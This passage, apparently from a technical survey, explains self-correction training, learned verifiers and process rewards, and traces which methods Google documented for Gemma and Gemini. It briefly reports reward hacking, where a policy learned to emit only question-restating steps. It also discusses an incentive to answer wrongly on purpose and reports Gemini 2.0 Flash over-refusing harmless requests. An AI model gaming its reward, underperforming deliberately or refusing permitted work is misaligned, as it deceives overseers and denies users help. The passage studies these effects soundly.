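Online reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the policy practises on its latest mistakes, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the gap between them stayed about the same. A policy can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by writing the best answer it can and then repeating it, but repeating a wrong first answer doesn't help on a new problem.

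### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe, short for self-correction via reinforcement learning, makes repetition less attractive. It uses REINFORCE with a verifiable reward, $r$, of 1 or 0.

Stage I improves the second attempt, $y_2$, while holding the first, $y_1$, close to what the original model would write:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\big)$$

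Since the first attempt stays about as flawed as before, the policy can raise its reward only by improving the second. The penalty on the first attempt is strong: $\beta_2 = 0.1$ for maths, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary KL penalty in Stage II.

Stage II trains both attempts together. The reward is $r(y_1)$ for the first attempt and $r(y_2)$ for the second, plus a progress bonus on the second of $\alpha\,(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$, with $\alpha = 10$. On the train question, changing the wrong answer C to the right answer B adds a bonus of 10, while changing B to C subtracts 10.

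| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Bonus | Total reward for second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the algorithm added up the rewards for both attempts, the model would have an incentive to get the first one wrong, because a correction would earn 11 in total and two right answers only 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt with only its own reward.

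This choice also simplifies the effect of the bonus. The first attempt's reward is fixed by the time the policy writes its second, so subtracting $10\,r(y_1)$ shifts the reward of every possible second attempt equally and, on average, has no effect on the update. The remaining term is $11\,r(y_2)$, so the bonus mainly makes the second attempt count for 11 times as much relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues' ablations don't include a run that uses this heavier weight without the subtraction.

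### How much did self-correction improve?

On 500 held-out MATH problems, the SCoRe policy scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. It corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 correct ones to incorrect, an imbalance very unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's headline 15.6-point improvement in self-correction is the change in the accuracy gap between attempts, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong answers accounts for 1.2. However, SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to fix, and the share it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

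Kumar and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Every part of SCoRe seems to help, though a difference of two points is only ten problems. The most demanding baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, whose first answer was right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's second answer was 2.6 points more accurate, but SCoRe generated about twice as much text to produce it.

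Huang and colleagues had argued that self-correction should be judged against other uses of the same compute. A majority vote among 32 independent solutions per problem raised SCoRe's accuracy by 7.4 points. Using the same budget for 16 solutions and one correction of each raised it by 10.5 points.

For coding, Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval, a different set. They also measured how often each model could repair faulty MBPP programs written by PaLM 2. Self-Refine is a prompting method that involves no training.

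| Method | Repair of PaLM 2's programs | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Self-Refine | 30.7% | 53.7% | 52.5% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as SCoRe, but made its own programs worse. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model has to train on its own mistakes. SCoRe's first attempts were no better than the original model's, so its final lead on HumanEval came entirely from correction.

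The training covered only two attempts. When Kumar and colleagues let the maths policy keep revising its answer for ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

### Training a separate verifier

A model that corrects itself has to judge an answer and write a better one, while a verifier only has to judge alternatives, which best-of-N sampling can supply. The wrong solutions that ReST-EM discards are useful for training a verifier.

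*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the Montreal institute Mila, Microsoft, the University of Edinburgh and Google DeepMind, uses wrong solutions as well as right ones for training. In each of three rounds, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and a checker labels them right or wrong. The method adds the right solutions to the policy's SFT data and uses both kinds to train a verifier with DPO, treating any right solution to a problem as preferred to any wrong one. At test time, the verifier ranks solutions by the likelihood it gives them.

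With Llama 2 models, picking the best of 64 solutions this way improved accuracy by 6 to 17 points on maths and 4 to 12 on coding over earlier self-training and verification methods. The self-training baselines gave only one answer, so part of that gain comes from having 64 tries. V-STaR also beat majority voting, a fairer comparison, on GSM8K, although its lead began to shrink beyond 64 solutions.

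After a few DPO updates, the verifier became much better at ranking solutions but worse at solving problems. This decline does no harm here, because a different model writes the solutions. Tang and colleagues found a similar split between ranking and writing in policies trained offline.

### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

Most verifiers read a solution and output a score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenRM, which trains verifiers to write text instead. The simplest version reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. The reward model in the SLiC-HF experiments had used the probability of "Good" in much the same way.

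A second version, GenRM-CoT, checks the solution step by step in writing before it answers. Because the written checks can contain mistakes of their own, the researchers sample 32 of them and average the results:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i\big), \qquad K = 32$$

Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th written check. If three checks of answer C gave "Yes" probabilities of 90%, 10% and 5%, its score would be 35%.

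The verifier learns from examples of good checks. For school maths, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks, and Zhang and colleagues kept those that reached the right verdict. That filter is weak on its own, since a random guess passes half the time, so they also showed Gemini a correct solution to compare against. This made the checks much more useful for training. The finished verifier doesn't need a correct solution to compare against. Training it to solve problems too improved its verdicts, up to a point.

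In one example, a solution to a word problem ignored the word "each" and so left out the cost of a second streaming service. A scoring verifier rated the solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT, which worked out the cost itself, rated it 0.0015.

The paper's abstract reports large gains, such as a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, but these start from the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers with no verifier at all. The advantage over a scoring verifier is smaller. The table shows results on four maths tests from MMLU, where both verifiers had trained only on school maths:

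| Test | No verifier | Scoring verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The last two tests have about 100 questions each, so the biggest leads are only three or four questions. These leads are more convincing because GenRM-CoT also led consistently on GSM8K, MATH and two word puzzles. The written reasoning seems to explain GenRM-CoT's advantage, since the version that answers "Yes" or "No" straight away did about as well as a scoring verifier or slightly better.

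On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the scoring verifier's best-of-32 result with five solutions instead of 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. However, it used 32 written checks per solution, or 160 in total. Fewer checks may be enough, since even one per solution could beat the scoring verifier on college mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to act as the verifier, with the same number of votes and no training. It did worse than fine-tuned Gemma models that were less capable overall. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that prompting alone doesn't make a model a good judge of reasoning.

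### Rewarding steps that make progress

A verifier that judges only finished solutions gives the policy little to learn from. If a ten-step solution fails at the ninth step, the verifier penalizes the first eight steps as much as the mistake. Process reward models score each step, but hiring people to label the steps is expensive, and models trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 or 2 points.

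Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, blamed the choice of score. Earlier automatic labels gave each step the chance that the policy would reach the right answer from there. This mixes up the step with the position it started from. A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 55% scores higher than one that raises it from 20% to 40%. They scored the change instead, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

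$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

$V^\mu(s)$ is the chance that a separate model $\mu$, called the prover, reaches a correct solution from the state before step $a$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance after that step. A process advantage verifier (PAV) learns to predict the difference, $A^\mu = Q^\mu - V^\mu$, from data in which the prover completes many partial solutions. The full reward for a step is $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ is a weight.

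Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing, because standard reinforcement learning already estimates that advantage from the final result. A very strong prover isn't useful either. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time from some point, and a good next step raises this to 40% while a bad one lowers it to 20%. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy $K$ tries and keep a correct one, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$:

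| Prover | Before the step | After the good step | After the bad step | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 30% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Best of 4 | 76% | 87% | 59% | 28 points |
| Best of 32 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | under 0.1 points |

The best-of-32 prover recovers from almost any mistake, so it succeeds about as often after a bad step as after a good one. Setlur and colleagues proved a version of this trade-off. A good prover must distinguish clearly between the policy's steps without ranking them too differently from the policy. It can even be weaker than the policy. In their experiments, $K = 4$ usually worked best, and a 9-billion-parameter prover improved a 27-billion-parameter policy more than a prover of the policy's own size did.

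The researchers tested PAVs on MATH with Gemma models. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, and the verifier keeps the most promising partial solutions. Beam search guided by PAVs was more than 8 points more accurate than using an ordinary verifier to choose among finished solutions. The paper's figures for compute efficiency are inconsistent. The abstract gives a gain of 1.5 to 5 times, while the results section gives 5 times for the largest model and 10 times for the other two.

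In reinforcement learning with the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, PAV rewards raised accuracy about 7 points above what rewarding only the final answer achieved, and reached the same accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. The PAV policy also solved some problems that the SFT model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy rewarded only for final answers did worse than the SFT model, apparently because its answers had become too similar. Rewarding useful steps in failed solutions may therefore help a policy find new solutions, which self-training filtered to correct answers struggles to do.

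### What happens without an answer key?

SCoRe and all three kinds of verifier can work on new problems without an answer key, but they need one for training. The experiments cover maths problems, short programs and word puzzles. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) observes that research on verifiable rewards has mostly stayed within such narrow tasks. It tries to widen the range by having a generative verifier compare each answer with a reference answer, which somebody must still supply, and using the verifier's confidence as the reward.

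A learned verifier also brings back the risk of reward hacking. Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme case when they rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success instead of by progress. The prover could solve the problem after a step that only restated the question, so such steps earned a high reward and the policy learned to produce nothing else. The original GenRM paper does not test for this problem. It uses the verifier only to choose among finished solutions and leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

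Longer training on verifiable rewards might teach self-correction without a special method. In SCoRe's ablations, reinforcement learning on single attempts reduced the drop in accuracy on a second attempt from 11.2 points to 2.4, even though the training included no revision. Rewarding the final answer also favours catching mistakes before the attempt ends, and Kumar and colleagues noticed that their policy occasionally did this. But their runs lasted at most 3,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, so neither paper shows how well later reasoning models correct themselves. In July 2025, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still described a "self-correction blind spot" in large language models.

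## Which of these methods were used to train Gemma?

The evidence about how Google trained Gemma comes mostly from Google DeepMind's technical reports on each main generation, along with a short passage in the BOND paper. The reports give few details of post-training (SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning), so conclusions about which methods were used depend heavily on the reports' exact wording.

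### What counts as evidence

A method's use is documented if a Google paper or report identifies it as a method used to train a specific released model. Citations, similar descriptions and shared authors are only indirect signs. Other methods have no public link to Gemma, but Google may still have used them. Google named the algorithm behind Gemma 1.1 only after releasing the model.

Shared authorship doesn't establish that a method was used to train Gemma. Seventeen of the BOND paper's 20 authors also contributed to *Gemma 2* (2024), so it would be surprising if they hadn't at least tried their own method on it. But Johan Ferret, Alexandre Ramé, Bilal Piot and Mathieu Blondel co-wrote the paper on online AI feedback (OAIF) and also contributed to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), yet OAIF doesn't appear in any Gemma report's account of post-training.

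| Release | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 | REINFORCE with a KL penalty | Documented |
| Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma, CodeGemma 1.1 | J-BOND | Documented |
| Gemma 2 | On-policy distillation, averaging of fine-tuned models | Documented |
| Gemma 2 | J-BOND, the full WARP procedure | Indirect |
| Gemma 3 | Modified versions of BOND, WARM and WARP | Documented |
| Gemma 3 | On-policy distillation | Indirect |
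| Gemma 3n | None named | No trace in the Gemma 4 report |
| Gemma 4 | The same methods as Gemma 3 | Indirect |

The other seven methods in the first section's table (SLiC-HF, ReST, RLAIF, IPO, Nash learning, OAIF and SCoRe) have no documented use in any of these releases.

### Gemma 1 and the switch to J-BOND

The Gemma team trained Gemma 1.0 with standard RLHF. According to the first version of *Gemma* (2024), they fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons by human raters, then trained the policy with "a variant of REINFORCE" and a KL penalty that kept it near the SFT model. A later revision of the report, which covers Gemma 1.1, refers only to a novel reinforcement learning algorithm.

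The team also used a large language model as a judge to compare answers from different models, sometimes with written rubrics or a constitution like Anthropic's. They used the judge's verdicts to choose SFT data, tune the reinforcement learning settings and limit reward hacking. This resembles RLAIF, but the reward model learned from human comparisons, not the judge's verdicts, so this isn't evidence that Google trained Gemma 1.0 with RLAIF.

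In July 2024, the BOND paper by Sessa and colleagues identified the novel algorithm as J-BOND and stated that Google had used it to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, and CodeGemma 1.1. RecurrentGemma has a different architecture from the other Gemma models, which are transformers, and CodeGemma specializes in programming, so Google evidently found J-BOND usable for more than one kind of model. J-BOND is the most clearly documented of these methods because the paper both names the released models and sets out the algorithm step by step. The paper doesn't give the settings used for those releases, such as how fast the anchor moved or when training stopped.

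The paper's evidence that J-BOND improved the released models is much weaker. Sessa and colleagues point out that Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 in human ratings of safety and instruction-following. But Gemma 1.0 7B, which Google trained with REINFORCE, had already beaten the same Mistral model on safety, winning 58% of comparisons. On instruction-following, it won 51.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 53.8%. (Both figures count a tie as half a win.)

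In the WARP paper's more direct comparison, release 1.1 did better than release 1.0 against the same Mistral models, but the two releases may have differed in more than the algorithm.

### Gemma 2: a similar algorithm and some averaging

The Gemma 2 team used "a similar RLHF algorithm as Gemma 1.1". The BOND paper identifies the Gemma 1.1 algorithm as J-BOND, so Gemma 2 was probably trained with something close to it. But "similar" could cover anything from a new setting to a new loss, and the *Gemma 2* paper neither names nor cites BOND.

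The team did use a new reward model, which was "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and put more emphasis on conversations with several turns. If that ratio held for the 27-billion-parameter policy, the reward model had roughly 270 billion parameters. The team doesn't describe the reward model as an average of several models or cite WARM.

Google used weight averaging, one part of WARP, to train Gemma 2, but the evidence doesn't show that it used the whole method. The Gemma 2 team ran their pipeline several times with different hyperparameters and averaged the resulting models, citing the WARP paper. Their description doesn't mention WARP's moving anchor, spherical interpolation, step back towards the starting weights or repeated rounds. Varying the hyperparameters is also closer to how WARM varies its reward models than to WARP, whose policies saw the prompts in different orders.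 The team averaged models after each phase of post-training, including SFT, whereas WARP merges policies from reinforcement learning.

### On-policy distillation

*Gemma 2* also describes a method that doesn't use preferences at all. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match a larger teacher's probabilities for the next token. At each position in a text, the student minimizes

$$-\sum_{v} \pi_T(v \mid \text{context})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context})$$

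where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Ordinary training gives the student one correct token per position. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible each alternative is.

In ordinary distillation, the contexts come from a fixed body of text. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 learned in this way during pretraining. In post-training, the team also ran distillation on text that the student had written itself, citing *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues. That paper introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). In its on-policy form, the student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position in that answer, and the student takes a training step to reduce the difference:

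$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. $D$ can be the KL divergence in either direction or a mixture of the two, much like BOND's Jeffreys divergence. The training step treats the sampled answer as fixed.

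Suppose a student begins its answer to the train question with "14:40 to 17:40 is 3 hours, and 17:15 is". The next digit should be 2, because 17:15 is 25 minutes earlier than 17:40. If the student gives 2 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%, the student's cross-entropy at this position is 0.53. The minimum is 0.20, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A training step moves the student towards 2 at a position where it had a 40% chance of making a mistake.

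A fixed set of teacher-written answers might never include this opening. If the teacher always counts forward from 14:40, imitating it gives the student no practice at subtracting from 17:40. In their work on SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with fixed examples of corrections. On-policy distillation also gives feedback on every token, while a reward model normally gives one score to the whole answer.

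If $D$ is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, the loss resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher as the reference policy. The RLHF penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, whereas the distillation loss pulls the student towards a better model, so no separate reward is necessary.

Matching probabilities token by token is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. Gemma 2 shares a tokenizer with the original Gemini, and Gemma 3 shares one with Gemini 2.0, so a Gemini model would be a convenient teacher. The Gemma team describes the post-training teacher only as a larger model. If Google trained that teacher with one of its preference methods, Gemma would have picked up some of the effects even if its own training never included that method.

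Distillation also makes it harder to judge how much reinforcement learning contributed. Most of the answers in Gemma 2's SFT data came from the teacher, and Sharma and colleagues found that imitating a strong enough teacher could match or beat the gains from AI feedback. Their experiments weren't about Gemma, but they would expect preference training to add least to a model with a strong teacher.

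### Gemma 3 names three methods

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is the most explicit of the reports. It documents that the reinforcement learning phase used "improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP, and it cites all three papers.

The team doesn't describe the improvements. It doesn't say how many reward models or policies it averaged, how fast the anchor moved or how many rounds it ran, so an outsider can't tell how much of each original algorithm remained.

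According to the report, the team used averaged reward models learned from human feedback, as in WARM, along with two kinds of verifiable reward: feedback from running code and ground-truth rewards for maths problems. For the maths rewards, the report cites work by DeepSeek and by Lambert and colleagues. This isn't evidence that the team used ReST-EM or SCoRe, which also rely on checkable answers, or DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, since many algorithms can use the same reward.

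BOND is convenient for combining several kinds of reward. It uses only the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so reward model scores for chat prompts and scores of 0 or 1 for maths problems don't need a common scale.

But the published J-BOND algorithm isn't well suited to rewards of 0 and 1. It penalizes the policy's answer only if that answer scores below both of the anchor's answers. On a maths problem, this means the policy must be wrong and the anchor right twice. If the anchor solves a problem half the time, J-BOND penalizes a quarter of the policy's wrong answers, but if the anchor solves it 10% of the time, J-BOND penalizes only 1% of them. The policy would then have to learn mostly by imitating the better of the anchor's two answers, which would be right 19% of the time. An improved version could easily fix this, for instance by sampling more answers, but the team hasn't said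 whether theirs does.

The evidence for on-policy distillation is weaker for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2. The team reports "an improved version of knowledge distillation" from a large instruction-tuned teacher and cites the GKD paper alongside two older distillation papers. In the Gemma 2 report, the team stated that the student learned from its own answers, but it doesn't say so for Gemma 3. Google probably kept the technique, but the report doesn't confirm this.

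### Gemma 3n and Gemma 4

Gemma 3n is a family of models that came out between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* cites a web page for it and describes parts of its architecture, such as its audio encoder, but not its post-training.

The Gemma 4 team reports a "similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3". The main difference is a thinking mode, in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. BOND, WARM, WARP and GKD don't appear in the text or references, although Sessa and Ramé are core contributors.

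The case that Gemma 4 used these methods therefore depends on vague wording: its training was "similar" to that of Gemma 3, which used "improved" versions of all three. It would be odd to call the training similar if Google had replaced all of them, but it could have dropped or replaced one. The team also doesn't explain how it trained the thinking mode. That could have required substantial changes to the reinforcement learning, because a long reasoning trace gives the policy many more ways to reach or miss a correct answer.

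### Did the methods make Gemma better?

Gemma 3 27B scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. On the Arena's Elo scale, this 118-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 66% for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* marks Gemma 3's score as preliminary, but the 95% confidence intervals extend at most 9 points in either direction, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the improvement.

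It is much harder to say what caused it. Gemma 2 27B had no teacher during pretraining, while Gemma 3 27B did. Gemma 3 also had more multilingual data, a slightly larger pretraining dataset and new post-training rewards. The benchmark results show where it gained most:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 |
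| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Gemma 3 gained more than 33 points on each of the two maths tests, but less than 11 on each of the others. BOND, WARM and WARP aren't designed specifically for maths, so they are unlikely to explain this pattern on their own. Rewards for correct maths answers and a teacher model that is good at maths are more plausible explanations, though the reinforcement learning algorithm may have helped the model learn from those rewards.

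Gemma also improved a lot between generations, although the team describes their RLHF algorithms as similar. In *Gemma 2*, human raters held conversations with the models and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 3.32, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B averaged 3.64 and Gemma 2 9B averaged 4.04. These gains probably came more from other changes, such as those to the teacher, the reward model and the data.

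The step from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was also large. In Arena results from June 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 and Gemma 3 27B scored 1366, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 62%. (Gemma 3's rating had risen by 28 points since its preliminary score, so ratings from different dates aren't directly comparable.)

Google could measure BOND's contribution by training two policies from the same SFT model with the same rewards, one with its improved version of BOND and one with REINFORCE, and having people compare the results. The Gemma team has published a similar controlled test for distillation in pretraining. A 2-billion-parameter model that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for one trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The team hasn't published such a test of BOND, WARM or WARP for any Gemma release.

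## Which of these methods can be traced into Gemini?

Google has published much less about training Gemini than about training Gemma. Its accounts of post-training for Gemini 1.0, 2.5 and 3 Pro describe stages of training and sources of reward, but don't name a reinforcement learning algorithm or any of the ten methods in the first section's table. Some of what they describe looks a lot like RLAIF and generative verifiers, but other developers have had similar ideas.

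### Gemini 1.0: RLHF in repeated rounds

*Gemini* (2023) describes a recipe much like InstructGPT's, with SFT, a reward model trained on human feedback, and then RLHF. Human experts wrote some of the SFT answers, and models generated others, which people sometimes reviewed or revised.

Google ran the last two stages as a loop. Reinforcement learning pushed the policy to the limits of the reward model, and Google kept collecting data to improve the reward model. This addresses the problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Gulcehre and colleagues had suggested something similar for ReST. Google cites a 2022 Anthropic paper for the RLHF stage.

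Google also found that the value of human feedback depended greatly on how it chose prompts and sampled candidate answers. RSO addresses the sampling problem, but Google doesn't describe the sampling strategy it used for Gemini, so the two can't be compared.

One result isolates the effect of RLHF. On image-understanding tasks, a Gemini Pro model trained with SFT and RLHF scored 0.223 (± 0.06) against one trained with SFT alone, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. If a slight preference counts as 0.5, as in the WARP evaluation, a model would get the same score by being slightly better on 45% of prompts and tied on the rest. RLHF clearly helped, but the result doesn't show which algorithm Google used.

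For Gemini's safety training, Google listed about 20 types of harm and wrote or generated prompts for them. A language model then revised its answers and chose between candidates, using variants of Google's content policy as "constitutions". Google describes this as loosely inspired by *Constitutional AI*. The chosen answers became SFT examples, which makes the method closer to filtered self-training than to RLAIF, where the AI's choices train a reward model.

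### Gemini 2.5: more kinds of reward

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports several changes to training since Gemini 1.5. The Gemini team used more compute for reinforcement learning and focused on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". It also changed the algorithm, which made long runs more stable, and trained the models in environments that required several actions and tool use.

Many methods fit this description. The moving anchor in WARP and J-BOND could make a long training run more stable, but so could a new way of clipping PPO's probability ratios. Verifiable rewards work with ReST-EM, SCoRe, GRPO and most other reinforcement learning algorithms.

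Self-correction in Gemini's thinking models doesn't show that they were trained with SCoRe. Google launched the first experimental thinking model in December 2024, three months after the SCoRe preprint, and the Gemini team used reinforcement learning to train these models to spend more computation on a problem before answering. But SCoRe trains a model on two separate attempts, with an instruction between them, while a thinking model reasons before giving a single answer. Rewarding only the final answer can also encourage a model to catch its mistakes along the way.

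Distillation is easier to assess because the team describes how it stored the teacher's predictions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 models, like those in the 1.5 series, learned from a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. To save storage, the team kept probabilities for only *k* tokens at each position. Storing predictions for later use requires text that already exists, but in on-policy distillation, which Google used for Gemma 2, the student writes new text throughout training. The team also cites two general distillation papers, from 2015 and 2018, but not the GKD paper. This passage therefore appears to describe ordinary distillation, though the team could have used the on-policy kind at another stage.

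Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena (then called LMArena), which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. The team credits better data, more compute, algorithmic changes and new capabilities. It also changed the architecture and pretraining, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of any one part of the reinforcement learning.

### Human and critic feedback

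The safety section of the 2.5 report has more detail about rewards. The team calls its approach reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The reward combines two sources:

- **The Data Reward Model** learns from human preferences, often comparisons between several answers to the same prompt.
- **The Critic** is a language model that the team prompts to grade answers against written rubrics.

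The Critic needs no new preference data, so the team can revise a rubric without collecting more labels. OAIF has the same advantage.

The train question shows why a developer might want both. The reward model from the first section gives A, B, C and D scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0, and at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the wrong answer C 36% of the time. Suppose a Critic adds 2 points to any answer with the correct journey time. C's share falls to 8%, and B's rises from 40% to 62%. But if the Critic misses the mistake and gives C the 2 points as well, C's share is 38%. (The simple addition is only for illustration, as the team doesn't explain how it combines the two.)

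The Critic has something in common with each of three methods from earlier sections:

| Method | What the model judges | How it learned to judge | Use of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's Critic | Answers, against a rubric | Prompting | Part of the reward |
| RLAIF | Pairs of answers | Prompting | Labels for a reward model |
| d-RLAIF | Single answers, from 1 to 10 | Prompting | The reward, apart from the KL penalty |
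| GenRM | Single solutions, as right or wrong | Fine-tuning | Choosing among finished solutions |

Of the three, d-RLAIF is the closest match to Gemini's training, since both use a prompted model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. However, the team doesn't report how large the Critic is or whether its grades come from token probabilities, as in d-RLAIF. Asking a capable model to grade an answer is also a fairly obvious idea, which Google's researchers could have had without Lee and colleagues' paper. As before, the only inspiration named in this part of the report is *Constitutional AI*, for SFT data.

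The phrase "model-based generative rewards", which the team uses for post-training in general, is even less specific. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes three kinds of model that the phrase could reasonably cover. StepFun used one to verify answers in science and maths, another to compare open-ended answers with a fixed reference, and a third to grade research reports against rubrics.

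Google's safety tests show how the finished models behaved, but to show how much the Critic contributed, Google would have to publish results from a model trained without it. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer policy violations on English text prompts but scored 13.2% lower on helpfulness and instruction-following because it refused too many harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.2% fewer violations than 1.5 Flash and scored 13.6% higher on helpfulness. Reporting both measures avoids a weakness of Lee and colleagues' harmlessness test, on which a policy that refused everything would score well.

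### From technical reports to model cards

Google's two main kinds of document about Gemini are technical reports, which resemble academic papers, and model cards, which are short summaries. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (April 2025), Google promised a detailed technical report for each model family. The cards contain much less about training methods than the reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for instance, mentions novel reinforcement learning techniques without naming them.

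Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives more detail than earlier cards, mostly about data. It lists crawled, licensed and synthetic data, and user data from Google's products. On methods, it has one sentence about reinforcement learning that can use multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It also lists human and critic feedback among its safety measures, so Google evidently kept that approach, or at least its name, for Gemini 3.

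Google DeepMind's cards for the later Flash models refer readers to earlier models. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists 3.7 Flash as the model's basis. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) for training data, and 3.6 Flash builds on 3.5 Flash. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers them to the card for 3 Pro.

The Gemini 3 Pro card, at the end of this chain, can't fully describe the newer models. Gemini 3.7 Flash has some knowledge of events up to March 2026, four months after that card was published. Google DeepMind also credits 3.7 Flash with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". It scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 48.6% for 3.6 Flash. The 3.7 Flash card doesn't identify the improvements or specify whether they affected training or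 only how the model reasons when answering.

| Model | Sources of reward described | What Google discloses about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | Reward model trained on human feedback | RLHF, in repeated rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 | Human preferences, Critic, verifiable rewards, generative rewards | Unnamed changes for stability |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | n/a | Unnamed novel techniques |
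| Gemini 3 Pro | Human and critic feedback | Reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Refers to an earlier card | Unnamed algorithmic improvements |

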